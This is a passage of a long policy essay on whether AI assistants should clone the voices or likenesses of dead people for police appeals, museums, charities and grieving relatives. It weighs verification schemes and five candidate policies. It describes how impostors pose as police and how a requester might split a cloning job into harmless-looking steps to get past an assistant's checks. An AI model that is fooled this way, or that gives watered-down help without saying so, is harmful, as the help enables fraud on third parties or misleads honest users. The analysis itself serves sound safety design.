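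The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs comes closer to requiring consent. For its most accurate clones, it has asked the speaker to read a text aloud, which a dead person can't do. For quick clones from a short clip, it has relied on users to confirm that they have the right to copy the voice, so a daughter with a few voicemails from her dead father has to judge for herself whether she has that right. ElevenLabs has accepted proxy consent in its own agreements. In 2024 it licensed the voices of dead actors, including Judy Garland and James Dean, from their estates.

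### How the model should behave

The Model Spec has one rule that directly affects Request D. A model that can generate speech should use only the preset voice that the user or operator selected, and operators can't override this. An OpenAI model that follows the rule won't itself speak in the father's voice. The wording leaves unclear whether the model could send his voicemails to another company's cloning tool.

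The other relevant rules are general. When a user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids the request, the model should assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so it could ask the daughter what her father called her, but not whether she is planning a fraud. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) helps explain these rules by noting that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, what will happen to its output, or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

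This rule seems to leave room for questions about consent. Asking the charity whether the parents have agreed is a request for a fact, and the answer would help make a better film. One could object that if the model will refuse whenever the answer is no, it is using the question in the way OpenAI wanted to avoid. But asking about permission is different from asking about intentions, because a charity can have excellent intentions and no permission. OpenAI should state this distinction explicitly, because a model that reads the current text cautiously might not ask the most useful question about Request C.

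If a user openly wants something deceptive, the model should decline that part and help with any legitimate aim behind it. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model refuses to help with the forgery but offers advice on appealing the insurer's decision. Similarly, if police asked for a fake doorbell video of a suspect, the model could refuse and offer to help them draft an appeal for real footage.

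OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes about teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, but none about likeness.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith prefer firm rules only where mistakes would do great harm, where judgement may be unreliable, or where the lack of a rule would invite manipulation. Voice fraud arguably fits the last case, since a fraudster can keep changing his story until it works. Police appeals vary too much for a simple rule to work well.

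Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from narrow rules. If it trained a model to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, the model might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This is a good reason not to require a referral to a grief counsellor in every reply to a request like D.

Under the constitution, the model should weigh harm to third parties, including whether the people who bear a risk have agreed to it. That gives the model reason to ask whether the parents in Request C have agreed, even though Anthropic's usage policy doesn't clearly require their permission. The model usually can't verify what a requester claims, so it should consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary by thezvi, lists the handling of claims to authority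 as an unresolved question.

### Whose honesty is at stake?

thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's aim that its models hold standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in many accounts of human ethics. Askell and Carlsmith apply these standards to what the model sincerely asserts. Writing a persuasive essay, or playing a part the user has set up, doesn't count as lying. A model could therefore draft the dead teenager's words in Request A without lying, because it wouldn't be telling the detectives that the boy said them.

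OpenAI reaches a similar result through different reasoning. It treats truthfulness as a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction, and a request for an invented speech is such an instruction.

The assistant's own honesty is therefore a poor test of whether it should help. An assistant that clones a living man's voice for a fraudster may tell the fraudster nothing false, but it should refuse because the fraudster will use the recording to deceive and rob somebody else. A detective's script also has an audience outside the conversation, so the assistant has to consider what those viewers will believe.

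Request B is different because the model would be talking to the audience directly. The museum set up the performance, but a visitor who wanders in halfway through may not realize it is one. A visitor who has heard the introduction can treat the simulated painter's answers about his childhood as part of the performance. If a visitor sincerely asks whether the painter really said something, the model should break character and answer truthfully. The museum shouldn't instruct it to do otherwise, even if this spoils the illusion.

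## How can an assistant know who is asking?

A provider's rule that allows police appeals but forbids pranks works only if the assistant can tell detectives from pranksters. The assistant usually has little evidence of who is asking. It sees the text of the conversation, any files the requester uploads and, on some services, an operator's instructions, which might state that every user is a serving officer.

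In an invented example, someone writing as Detective Sergeant Ruth Marlow asks a general-purpose assistant for a film like the one in Request A. The sender gives a badge number and a case reference, and attaches a letter with the force's crest, along with a photograph and a 20-second voice clip of Anna Reed, aged 19. According to the letter, she was murdered in March. In the script, Anna asks anyone who saw a red van that night to call.

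The person asking may be a detective, but he may also be Anna's former boyfriend, who wants to send the film to her parents while she is alive and on holiday, or a man with a grudge against a neighbour who drives a red van. Anyone can copy the crest from the force's website onto a letter, and the assistant has no staff list to check the badge number against. If it can search the web, it may find no report of Anna's death, which would be a reason to doubt the boyfriend's request. The man with the grudge could avoid this problem by picking a real murder and copying the details from a newspaper.

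### Posing as police

Phone and internet companies have dealt with this problem for years, because criminals pose as police to get customers' data. Many of these criminals use the *emergency data request*, which lets an officer ask for someone's data without a court order when a life is in danger. Companies are afraid to refuse these requests. The American phone company Verizon received more than 127,000 police demands in the second half of 2023, including over 36,000 emergency requests, and handed over records in about 90 per cent of cases, according to Krebs on Security (2024), a cybercrime news site.

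One seller charged between $1,000 and $3,000 for each successful fake request, offered refunds, and claimed to control government email accounts in more than 25 countries. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) describes criminals selling stolen subpoenas and offering lessons for $100. It also describes a fake request that PayPal turned down, which cited a supposed child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code.

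Verizon was less careful in a case that 404 Media uncovered. A stalker sent the company a fake warrant from a Proton Mail address, which anyone can create. The digital rights group EFF points out that he used the name of an officer who didn't exist and left out a form that his state requires. Verizon still gave him the victim's address and phone logs, and he drove with a knife to where he thought the victim lived.

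A genuine police address wouldn't have proved much either. Malwarebytes' *“ViLE” members posed as police officers and extorted victims* describes an American prosecution in which one defendant allegedly used a real Bangladeshi police account to request data from social media companies.

An impostor posing as a police officer has a ready excuse for being in a hurry and not answering questions. Posing as a charity or a bereaved daughter is attractive because asking for proof seems unkind. Nobody appears to have counted how often people do either to get a replica from an AI assistant, but fake charities regularly appear after disasters, and fraudsters phone old people pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. A cloned voice would help with the grandchild fraud, and Request D is an obvious way to ask for one.

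The number of impostors also depends on the provider's rules. If a provider announces that its assistant will help anyone who claims to be a detective, more people will falsely claim to be one.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let *b* be the benefit of helping a genuine requester rather than refusing, *h* the harm of helping an impostor, and *p* the share of requests that are genuine. On average, helping produces a net benefit of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*).

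Only the ratio of harm to benefit affects the threshold. Other software may make the replica anyway, which people often give as a reason that refusing is pointless, but that software would be available to the detective as well as the fraudster. If its availability halves both *b* and *h*, the threshold doesn't change.

Suppose a police film made for an impostor does fifty times as much harm as one made for a real detective does good. Helping everyone who asks then does more good than harm only if more than 50/51 of requests, or about 98 per cent, are genuine. If 90 per cent are genuine, there are nine real detectives for each impostor, and the harm from the impostor's film outweighs the good from the other nine.

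Now suppose the provider adds a check that 95 per cent of genuine requesters and 5 per cent of impostors pass. The table shows what happens to 1,000 requests, with the benefit of one genuine film counted as 1. All the numbers are invented.

| | 90% genuine at the start | 50% genuine at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Net result of helping everyone | −4,100 | −24,500 |
| Genuine requesters who pass | 855 of 900 | 475 of 500 |
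| Impostors who pass | 5 of 100 | 25 of 500 |
| Genuine share of those who pass | 99.4% | 95% |
| Net result of helping those who pass | +605 | −775 |

The check is good enough in the first case but not in the second. On its own, it is enough only if at least about 72 per cent of requests are genuine before checking.

The true share of genuine requests for police replicas is unknown. The nearest figure comes from Kodex, a company that screens police data requests for technology firms. It told Krebs on Security that in one year it had handled 1,597 emergency requests, of which 485, or about 30 per cent, failed a second round of verification. Some of those may have come from real officers with poor paperwork, and the people who want data may not be the same people who want fake videos. But if 30 per cent of requests for police replicas were fake, the check in the table would raise the genuine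 share to 97.8 per cent, just short of the threshold.

A second check of the same quality would raise a 50 per cent share to 99.7 per cent, provided that impostors who pass the first check are no more likely than other impostors to pass the second. This is often false. Someone who controls a detective's mailbox can receive both login codes and follow-up questions sent there, and can answer the questions. A phone call to the police station would be a more independent test.

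The assistant can also make help worthwhile by reducing *h*. If an impostor could do only five times as much harm as a genuine requester does good, the threshold would fall to 83 per cent. A disclosure spoken as part of the script helps more than a caption, which anyone can crop out. Providing one finished recording is also much safer than providing a reusable copy of the voice, which an impostor could later use to ask people for money.

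A private audience lowers *h* less than one might expect, because the fraudster who sends Request D can easily promise that nobody else will hear the message. The wording of the message protects people better, since a father saying he was proud when his daughter passed her driving test is of little use for stealing money from a bank account. Privacy does limit the damage when the requester is who she says she is but has lied about something smaller, such as whether her brother agrees.

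### Four separate facts

If Detective Sergeant Marlow turns out to be real, the assistant has established her *identity* but still doesn't know whether she has the *authority* to commission the film for her force, whether anyone on Anna's side has given *permission*, or whether the film's *purpose* is acceptable.

| Fact | Useful evidence | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A passport checked against a live photo | Whether her force knows about the film |
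| Authority | Confirmation from the force's press office | Whether Anna's parents agree |
| Permission | Confirmation from the parents themselves | Whether the script is fair to the van's driver |
| Purpose | The script and the publication plan | Whether the force will stick to them |

People can meet some of these conditions and badly fail others. The Florida officers who typed false laboratory reports in *State v. Cayward* were real police acting with prosecutors' knowledge, but their purpose was to trick a suspect. The makers of synthetic videos of dead Chinese celebrities may have been real businesses. Shi and DiFranzo cite an investigation that linked such videos to a commercial market, including paid courses in recreating people. If the maker of a video of the singer Qiao Renliang had proved its identity, his father would have known whom to complain to, but the maker would still have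 lacked the father's permission.

People can also consent to the use of their likeness for an unacceptable purpose. iStart's *Digital speech gets neural overhaul* quotes an early Microsoft code of conduct that banned simulating the voices of politicians or government officials "even with their consent". Even if a politician agreed, the voters who heard the voice would still be at risk.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for laboratories, treats most of these facts separately. Applicants must show who they are, that they belong to the organisation, that they may apply on its behalf, and that the research fits its mission. A form for replicas could copy these questions, but it would also need one about the person being replicated.

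### Checks in the conversation

An assistant can ask Marlow which force she works for and whether Anna's parents have agreed. It can also look for mistakes in the request. The FBI advises companies to watch for doctored signatures and logos and for legal codes from the wrong country, since a foreign force wouldn't normally attach an American subpoena. An assistant can make these checks quickly, and it might have caught Verizon's stalker by looking up the officer's name. But a more careful impostor can ask a different AI system to find the mistakes first.

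Identity documents uploaded to a chat are weak evidence. Anthropic's own checks, described in *Identity verification on Claude*, require an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and users may also have to take a live selfie. The company won't accept scans, screenshots or employee badges. Everything Marlow attached would fail these checks, and the assistant shouldn't treat her letter as proof just because she sent it.

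A death certificate is useful in Request D, since the greatest danger is that the "dead father" is alive. But in England and Wales anyone can order a copy of a death certificate, so having one doesn't prove the requester is a relative. It also doesn't show whose voice is on the voicemail, so a fraudster could submit one man's genuine certificate with a recording of another man.

Probate papers show who manages a dead person's property. For the painter in Request B, they would help the museum find the right person to ask. They don't show what the painter wanted, and a murdered teenager rarely leaves an estate that needs probate.

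### Checks by the operator

An operator has more time than the assistant and can check who someone is outside the conversation. A grief-video company can meet the daughter on a video call, look at original documents and ask to speak to her brother. A company that serves police forces can limit access to staff accounts and send a code to each officer's official email address.

Official email addresses are better evidence of who is asking than free ones, but criminals steal them. Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent who founded Kodex, told Krebs on Security that he had alerted the US cybersecurity agency to hacked government addresses more than a dozen times in nine months, and that the agency hadn't known about them.

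Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, recommended that companies call back to confirm a request and push police to use dedicated portals, according to Android Authority. The caller has to look up the number independently, because a number in Marlow's letter may lead to the impostor. An assistant that can send email could contact the press office itself, but the office might reasonably suspect a scam. heise online's *Targeting user data* reports that criminals in Germany have tried a similar trick on the police.

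The model receives only the operator's instructions and can't see any of these checks. A line such as "all users have permission" could mean that staff phoned the parents or that the user ticked a box. Of the 93 systems that Shi and DiFranzo audited, only 11 described verifying identity and three relied on a contract with an organisation. Operators should state what their staff checked and when, so that the model can weigh the claim properly. An operator has accepted the provider's terms and can lose its account for lying, a penalty that may matter little to an anonymous user.

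### Checks by the provider

A provider can compare requests across many services. If three different "detectives" send the same photograph of Anna, individual operators might not notice, but the provider could. Kodex does something similar for 60 technology companies. It pools information about the officials who send requests and gives a higher rating to those with a long record of valid requests.

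Impostors can exploit this kind of rating by building a good record first. Donahue describes a scammer who asks a company to freeze an account, which reveals no data, and returns weeks later to ask for the money. Someone posing as Marlow might begin with a missing-person poster. A good history should therefore count for less when the new request is much more dangerous than the earlier ones.

AI companies already vet some customers for other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in software could come from someone repairing it or someone planning to break into it. The company therefore gives certain users more access based on who they are. Individual members must pass a government ID check, and since September 2026 they have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's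 *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey requirement makes it harder for someone else to use a trusted person's account.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access. An organisation applies once and assigns places to its staff, and Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw the access. Approved security firms can also apply to use the model on a customer's behalf, if the customer receives only the finished work and never instructs the model. This arrangement would suit replicas well, because a vetted studio could make films for police forces and charities without any detective needing access to the cloning tool.

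Anthropic also has a programme for life sciences, but neither company appears to have one for replicas of the dead. The programmes that cover likeness are for living speakers.

OpenAI lets eligible customers copy a voice from a recording. The speaker must record a fixed sentence saying that they own the voice and consent, and the recording must match the voice sample. Microsoft's *Limited Access* describes stricter conditions for its custom voices. Microsoft accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, and it must approve each use. It also reserves the right to use speaker recognition to check that the person who consented is the person in the training audio. In the statement Microsoft provides, speakers give their own name and the company's, so another company can't easily reuse the recording. Microsoft also requires approval for custom video avatars.

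This is good evidence of permission because it ties the consent to the voice, which a death certificate can't do. But neither company describes an alternative for the estates or parents of the dead, so a museum would fail the check even if the painter's estate supported it. A provider could allow proxy consent by having its staff confirm the death, identify the closest relatives and speak to them directly. People who are dying and want a replica could also record the statement while they still can.

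### What checking costs

Verification exposes people with genuine requests to new risks. When Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026, some users worried that the company would keep their data or use it for other purposes, TechRadar reported. Anthropic says that it uses the data only to confirm identity and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. Records kept for replica requests would be more intimate, since they might include a death certificate, the family's disagreements and the voice of a murdered child. Anthropic also normally requires customers in its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, a condition that a security firm may accept more readily than a woman writing to a replica of her dead father.

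The checks also favour large organisations. A charity run by four volunteers may have no email domain and won't have a Microsoft account manager. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Poor families face several smaller obstacles. Their relative may have left too little for probate, and their only identification may be expired or a temporary paper document, neither of which Anthropic accepts. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions to its process.

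A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate among small organisations. In the invented example, 5 per cent of genuine requesters failed the check. Suppose small charities make up a tenth of genuine requesters and 40 per cent of them fail. The overall rate would still be 5 per cent if only about 1 per cent of everyone else failed. Providers should therefore measure failures separately for small organisations and individuals, and let people who lack one document offer other evidence, such as a call from a hospice or a solicitor.

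A full identity check is probably excessive for Request D. The provider would learn who the daughter is, but whether her father is dead matters more. A determined fraudster could also find a tool that doesn't require identification.

Verification also does little to stop genuine officials from misusing their position, which gives them more power to do harm as well as better reasons to ask. A real detective might want the van's driver charged and write a script that points to him. Passing a check could make this easier if the assistant then stopped reading scripts carefully. In its cyber programme, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses.

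To address misuse by insiders in its biology programme, OpenAI asks organisations to give staff ways to report misconduct, periodically review who has access, and name a person to watch for internal threats. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI also mentions separating duties so that one privileged person can't do everything alone. A police force could separate duties for replicas by having an officer from outside the investigation approve the script before Marlow can send it to the assistant.

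## How should the assistant answer?

Even when a detective has proved her identity and a colleague has approved her script, the assistant has to decide whether to make the film. It could refuse all replicas, trust recognised institutions, require the subject's prior consent, help on certain conditions, or help with anything lawful.

### Refuse every replica

Under this policy, the assistant declines to make any realistic replica that speaks in the first person, whoever asks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett came close to defending it. In a 2023 essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called "counterfeit people" the most dangerous artifacts in human history and wanted to outlaw making them and passing them on. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions reduces his argument to two premises, that governments should outlaw anything that risks undermining democracy or freedom, and that counterfeit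 people risk undermining both.

The first premise is too broad, because a newspaper with one rich owner also carries some risk to democracy. The size of the risk matters, and a museum's talking replica of a painter carries very little. Dennett was also writing about fakes that can pass for real. He wanted manufacturers to mark them with something like the hidden pattern on banknotes, so that phones and televisions could warn the viewer. He might have accepted the Rotterdam police film, which the police openly called a deepfake. Applying his argument to labelled replicas of the dead therefore extends it beyond the fakes he was writing about.

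A better argument for refusing is that the requester may lose very little. Nobody has shown that a replica brings in more witnesses or donations than an ordinary film, and the assistant can still help detectives write an appeal for the victim's mother to read. Labeling a replica as fabricated also leaves some of the false impression in place. Finally, a flat rule is hard to get around, because falsely claiming to be a police officer doesn't change the answer.

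The policy is hardest to justify to someone like Michael Bommer, who was dying and wanted a replica of himself. Refusing him overrides his decision about his own voice. A defender can reply that he could still go to a specialist company, as he did, but fraudsters can go elsewhere too, which makes refusal less effective.

### Trust recognised institutions

Under this approach, the assistant helps any police force, museum or registered charity that proves its identity, and leaves the ethical decisions to that institution. This position is also a reconstruction. AI companies' approval schemes for particular partners partly resemble it, but none goes this far.

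The institution usually knows much more than the assistant. Detectives have met the parents and can consult lawyers, and they answer to courts and complaints bodies. An assistant that overrules them after reading two pages of text may be wrong.

But the video of Christopher Pelkey was shown in court to a judge, prosecutors and a defence lawyer, and none of them stopped it. A higher court put this right, but that took 17 months and happened only because a convicted man had a right to appeal. A dead teenager whom the police misrepresent can't appeal, and in some places his parents would have no claim either.

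Askell and Carlsmith list legitimate authority among the values their model should weigh, along with privacy, honesty and the protection of vulnerable groups. That seems about right. A police force deserves some extra trust, but the assistant should still read the script for any fabrication the police request.

### Require the subject's prior consent

Spitale and Germani are the clearest supporters of this policy. They think a replica of a dead person should rest on an informed decision that person made while alive, much as a will does. It should be used for remembrance or grief support, mainly in private, and never for commerce, political persuasion or court proceedings. Heirs could pause or retire it, but it shouldn't develop beyond the limits the person set.

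They also object to the Pelkey video because dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and no record of his life could include that experience. The same objection applies to Request A, the police appeal. The murdered teenager's messages date from before the attack, so they are weak evidence of what he would say to the people who saw it.

This policy gives the most weight to the subject's own decision, as the public did in the survey about Catherine. However, it rules out replicas of nearly everyone who has already died, including people who would have been delighted. A defender can reply that this problem is temporary, because anyone now alive can leave instructions, and that going without a replica is a small loss. The museum in Request B, for example, can play the painter's interviews instead. The reply is less convincing for Request D. The father had probably never thought about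 voice cloning, so his silence is poor evidence that he would mind his daughter hearing three kind sentences.

Prior consent may also permit too much. In *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) consider replicas of Holocaust survivors that would generate new answers. They doubt that anyone can give informed consent to this, because nobody can predict the answers. Many survivors are also old, and may agree mainly because they want their stories to last. An interactive replica therefore needs limits on what it will discuss, even with a signed consent form.

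### Help on conditions

Kozlovski and Makhortykh take their framework from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who hold that making a replica is permissible if five conditions are met: informed consent, at least some positive value, openness with the people who encounter the replica, reasonable steps to reduce harm, and a situation that doesn't call for the real person.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh illustrate the last condition with a Google advertisement from the 2024 Olympics, in which a father asked a chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to a hurdler. People objected, mainly because they felt a fan letter should come from the fan, and Google withdrew the advertisement. A victim's statement to a sentencing judge is probably another case, since much of its value depends on who is speaking.

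Danaher and Nyholm would allow a likeness that has very little positive value. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think this is too permissive for likenesses of genocide survivors, and want the benefits to outweigh the risks. An assistant could extend their idea by requiring more as the possible harm grows. The scale below is a reconstruction, and it is looser than Danaher and Nyholm's principle in one respect, because it usually accepts proxy consent.

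| Kind of replica | What the assistant needs before it helps |
|---|---|
| Private scripted message with harmless words | The requester's account of who the subject was and who will hear it |
| Public scripted film | The closest relatives' agreement to the exact script, a notice naming its author, and confirmation from outside the conversation |
| Public film that asks for money or political support | Everything a public scripted film needs, and evidence that the subject cared about the cause |
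| Public interactive replica | Relatives' or the estate's agreement, confirmation from outside the conversation, approved sources, forbidden topics, a constant notice and testing before it opens |
| Replica that accuses someone or serves as evidence | Nothing is enough, and the assistant declines |

An impostor can lie about any condition, and two honest people with the same request may get different answers because one explains it better. The scale is designed to limit the problem of lying. For a private message, it restricts the wording, which protects people even if the requester is lying. For a public film, it relies on a check by the operator or provider, so a plausible explanation isn't enough.

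Askell and Carlsmith add that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. This is fair to the assistant, but it doesn't help the person whose voice a fraudster has used. Unequal treatment is harder to remove, but publishing the conditions would help because honest requesters could then see what they need to provide.

### Help with anything lawful

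OpenAI gives some of the best reasons for this policy, although it doesn't adopt it. The company wants its models to follow instructions within set limits, even when some people would dislike the result. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it writes, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without making the user justify the business. But OpenAI has rules that users can't override, and it has its own restrictions on likeness.

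On grief, Hatherley and colleagues cite the philosopher Podosky, who argues against restricting chatbots of the dead because restriction is paternalistic. This argument supports helping the daughter in Request D, who would be risking her own feelings, but not the charity in Request C, where the parents would bear much of the harm. A policy of helping with every lawful replica is therefore a reconstruction that goes beyond Podosky's argument.

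The main problem is that the law has large gaps. In California, for example, it probably gives the parents in Request C no say. Supporters can answer that voters should fix bad laws, and that nobody elected the AI company. They have a point, especially if a few providers come to control most of the tools, because their combined refusals would then work much like a ban. But at present, a charity that one assistant turns away can still hire a studio or an actor.

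### The four requests under each policy

The table assumes that each requester is genuine.

| Policy | A. Police appeal | B. Painter's portrait | C. Charity film | D. Father's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every replica | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Trust institutions | Help | Help | Help | Decline, since she isn't an institution |
| Require prior consent | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
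| Help on conditions | Help once the force and the parents confirm the script and notice | Help within agreed limits, after suggesting recorded interviews | Decline unless the parents agree and the child cared about the cause | Help with one harmless recording |
| Help with anything lawful | Help, with a label where the law requires one | Help, with the notices the law requires | Help in California; elsewhere it may depend on the parents | Help |

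Refusing every replica and requiring prior consent give the same answer in these four cases, because none of the subjects agreed before dying. The two rules give different answers for someone like Bommer, who did agree.

Request C is a strong argument against both trusting institutions and helping with anything lawful. Under either policy, a charity could invent a speech for a dead child without the parents' knowledge, and the assistant might never have a reason to ask about the parents.

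People who disagree about Request A mostly disagree about whether parents can consent on behalf of a murdered teenager. If they can, the remaining questions are practical ones about the script and the notice, but if only he could have consented, no amount of care makes the request acceptable. For a one-minute appeal, the parents' consent is probably enough, since most people would want their killer caught. It would not be enough if the teenager had feared what publicity might do to his family.

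In Request B, the estate's consent matters less than the invented answers. The estate can approve a list of sources, but visitors will still hear opinions the painter never expressed. The conditional policy allows this with limits. Someone who cares more about the historical record than drawing a crowd could reasonably refuse.

Trusting institutions has an odd result, because the assistant would help a police force broadcast words invented for a dead boy to a whole country but refuse the woman in Request D, who wants to hear three sentences in private. Helping on conditions is the only policy of the five under which the assistant asks about the parents in C and still helps the daughter in D. This makes it the most defensible policy, though it is also the hardest to apply consistently.

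### If the charity wants no label

Suppose the parents in Request C agree and the child had raised money for the same cause, but the charity doesn't want a notice on the film. An assistant following the conditional policy should ask what the charity dislikes about the notice. If a caption would spoil the picture, the script can include a spoken disclosure, as Joaquin Oliver's message in *The Shotline* did.

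If the charity fears that a notice would reduce donations, it expects some donors to give because they don't know they are watching a replica. The assistant should then decline to make the replica and offer a film with a narrator instead. The charity would get its unlabelled film under a policy of trusting institutions, but under a policy of following the law it would get one only where no label is required.

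### If a brother objects

In Request D, the daughter may mention that her brother hates the idea. Shi and DiFranzo would consider his objection but not give him a veto, and they think the remedy should address his specific complaint. If he objects to her using a voicemail their father left him, she can leave that recording out. If he is afraid of hearing the message by accident, she can keep it off the shared family computer.

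The content of his objection matters more than its strength. If he says "I can't bear this," he is describing his own feelings, and she can respect them and still listen alone. "Dad told me he never wanted this" is evidence of what the father wanted, and if she believes it, the assistant should suggest cleaning up the real voicemails instead.

A brother's objection to the police film in Request A should carry more weight because he couldn't easily avoid seeing the film. The police should pause the film while they consider his objection.

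### If the painter left instructions

Shi and DiFranzo mention a proposal by Harbinja and colleagues for an enforceable "do not bot me" clause, which people could use to forbid replicas of themselves. The painter in Request B died forty years ago, so he can't have written one. But if he wrote, "Nobody is to speak for me when I am dead," that plainly covers a talking portrait, and the assistant should decline to make one even though the estate agrees. The museum can still play interviews he gave willingly.

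Other instructions are harder to interpret. A request to burn his letters is a reason not to use them as source material, but it doesn't show much about whether he would have objected to a copy of his voice. If he refused to let an actor play him in a film, he would probably have disliked a replica too. When the wording is unclear, the museum should ask people who knew him, and the assistant should favour recordings in the meantime.

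An assistant that trusted institutions would help because the museum and the estate want it to. In many places, an assistant that followed only the law would also help. Both would ignore the best available evidence of what the painter wanted.

### If police want to trick a suspect

Suppose the police want a recording in which the cloned voice of a suspect's living friend says he has told detectives everything. Some American courts allow officers to tell a suspect this kind of lie in person, so an assistant that trusted institutions or helped with anything lawful might make the recording.

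The assistant should decline to clone the friend's voice. The friend hasn't agreed, and the suspect or his associates may attack him as an informer. The recording could also produce a false confession. Labeling it as synthetic wouldn't help, because the trick works only if the suspect believes the voice is real. If the friend is willing to cooperate, he can make the call himself and the police don't need a clone. The assistant can still help detectives prepare questions based on evidence they actually have.

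The assistant should also remember the request later in the conversation. Askell and Carlsmith compare someone who asks how to whittle a knife with someone who asks how to whittle one so he can kill his sister. They think the model can stay wary of the second person for the rest of the conversation, even if he claims to be joking. If the detective next asks for the friend's voice saying only "call me back", the assistant has good reason to decline that as well.

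### Alternatives to a replica

Often the simplest alternative is for a living person to speak. Pelkey's sister, for example, could have read her script to the judge herself, and he would have heard almost the same words from the person who wrote them. A parent could do this for the police or the charity, or a narrator could if the parents found it too painful.

Using real recordings avoids inventing anything. Brown explains that the appeal court accepted the ones in the Pelkey video. A program can also make recordings feel conversational. When James Vlahos's father was dying, Vlahos recorded about a dozen one-hour interviews with him. He then built "Dadbot", which matched people's questions to written replies, stories, songs and clips of his father's voice.

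Dadbot sometimes had no good answer. Shi and DiFranzo think such gaps can be useful because they show where the record ends, whereas a fluent model would hide them. Of the 93 systems they audited, 45 take Dadbot's approach and keep to scripts or recordings.

A museum with letters but no recordings could limit the script to documented words. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that a replica could say "I" only when quoting the person and introduce everything else with a disclaimer. Or it could use the third person throughout, as in "She believed". They admit this would make the experience less immersive. A replica voice reading a real letter still needs a notice, because the person wrote the words but didn't say them aloud.

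A selection of real quotations can also mislead. Kozlovski and Makhortykh discuss Eva Kor, who survived medical experiments at Auschwitz and later announced that, in her own name, she forgave all Nazis, which other survivors found controversial. She had also spoken of anger and sorrow. A replica that quoted only her forgiveness would reduce her to a caricature, and one that dwelt on her anger would hide what she most wanted to say. Someone who knew her views should check the selection as well as the wording.

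They also object to having her likeness say something as harmless as "Come hear me speak at the museum this Thursday", because it would turn her into a puppet. The museum in Request B could easily make this mistake in its advertising, even if it took care with the exhibit.

For a public project, the assistant can draft the consent form and the notice before anyone generates a face or voice. If the charity in Request C can't fill in the parents' names, it will find out before it has paid for a film. If the project is dropped at that stage, there is only a draft form to discard and no finished video that could spread.

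If the assistant offers a substitute for what was requested, it has to say so. Anthropic's list of failures it wants its models to avoid includes giving someone a watered-down version of a task without explanation. A museum that asked for a talking likeness of a painter should know that it is getting an archive search instead, and should be free to decline.

### Writing the words and making the video

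An assistant might decline to generate a replica but agree to write its script. Askell and Carlsmith give some support for this distinction. They consider direct harm generally worse than harm through someone else's free choice, and compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

The comparison doesn't separate a script from a video very well, because in both cases somebody else decides whether to publish. It matters more which part of the work makes the harm possible. A fraudster can easily write "Mum, I've lost my phone", so nearly all the harm comes from the cloned voice. In the Pelkey case, the appeal judges objected mainly to the video showing Pelkey speaking thoughts his sister had imagined for him. Whoever wrote those words contributed at least as much to that problem as whoever animated the photograph.

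The assistant's responsibility also depends on what it knows. If a novelist wants a speech by a dead painter, the assistant can write it, because readers expect novelists to invent. If a museum says the speech is for a replica, the assistant should apply the same conditions to the script as to the finished video, even if another company's software will make the video.

A requester can also divide the work into pieces that look harmless. He might ask the assistant to clean up a voicemail, then write a few lines in the speaker's style, and finally recommend a voice-cloning tool. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that it can help to think of responses as policies. The assistant should consider what the pieces would make together, and what would happen if it helped everyone who asked for them in that order.

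The same reasoning applies when someone else has written the script. An assistant that only supplies the voice still has to check the script, since it may contain an accusation against a neighbour or a request for money.

Partial help can make a replica more acceptable. If the police have written a line in which the teenager describes his killer, the assistant can explain why they should cut it. Refusing to work on the script would leave the line in. But editing is justified only if the film would be acceptable afterwards, because correcting the grammar of a fraudulent message, for example, makes the fraud more convincing.

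### Two sample replies

These replies follow the conditional policy and assume that the provider allows voice cloning. For Request A, the assistant might write:

> I can help with this appeal. Before I make any video or audio, our staff will need to confirm the project with your press office and speak to his parents. Have they both seen the exact script, and has anyone else close to him objected? In the meantime, I can draft the consent form and a notice telling viewers that detectives wrote the words. I won't record any line about who attacked him or what he saw, because viewers could mistake it for evidence. I can also write a version for one of his parents to read beside a photograph, if they are willing.

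The assistant describes a check that applies to everybody instead of asking whether the sender is really a detective, so a real officer has no reason to feel accused. An impostor gets a blank form and a notice, both of which he could have written himself.

For Request D, it might write:

> I'm sorry about your dad. I can make this as a single recording, using his voicemails and the words you've written. I won't make up any memories. For messages like this, I leave out anything about money, passwords or urgent favours, and I don't keep a reusable copy of the voice. I can also clean up the original voicemails if you'd like. Is there a name he used for you that you'd like me to include, and will anyone else hear the recording?

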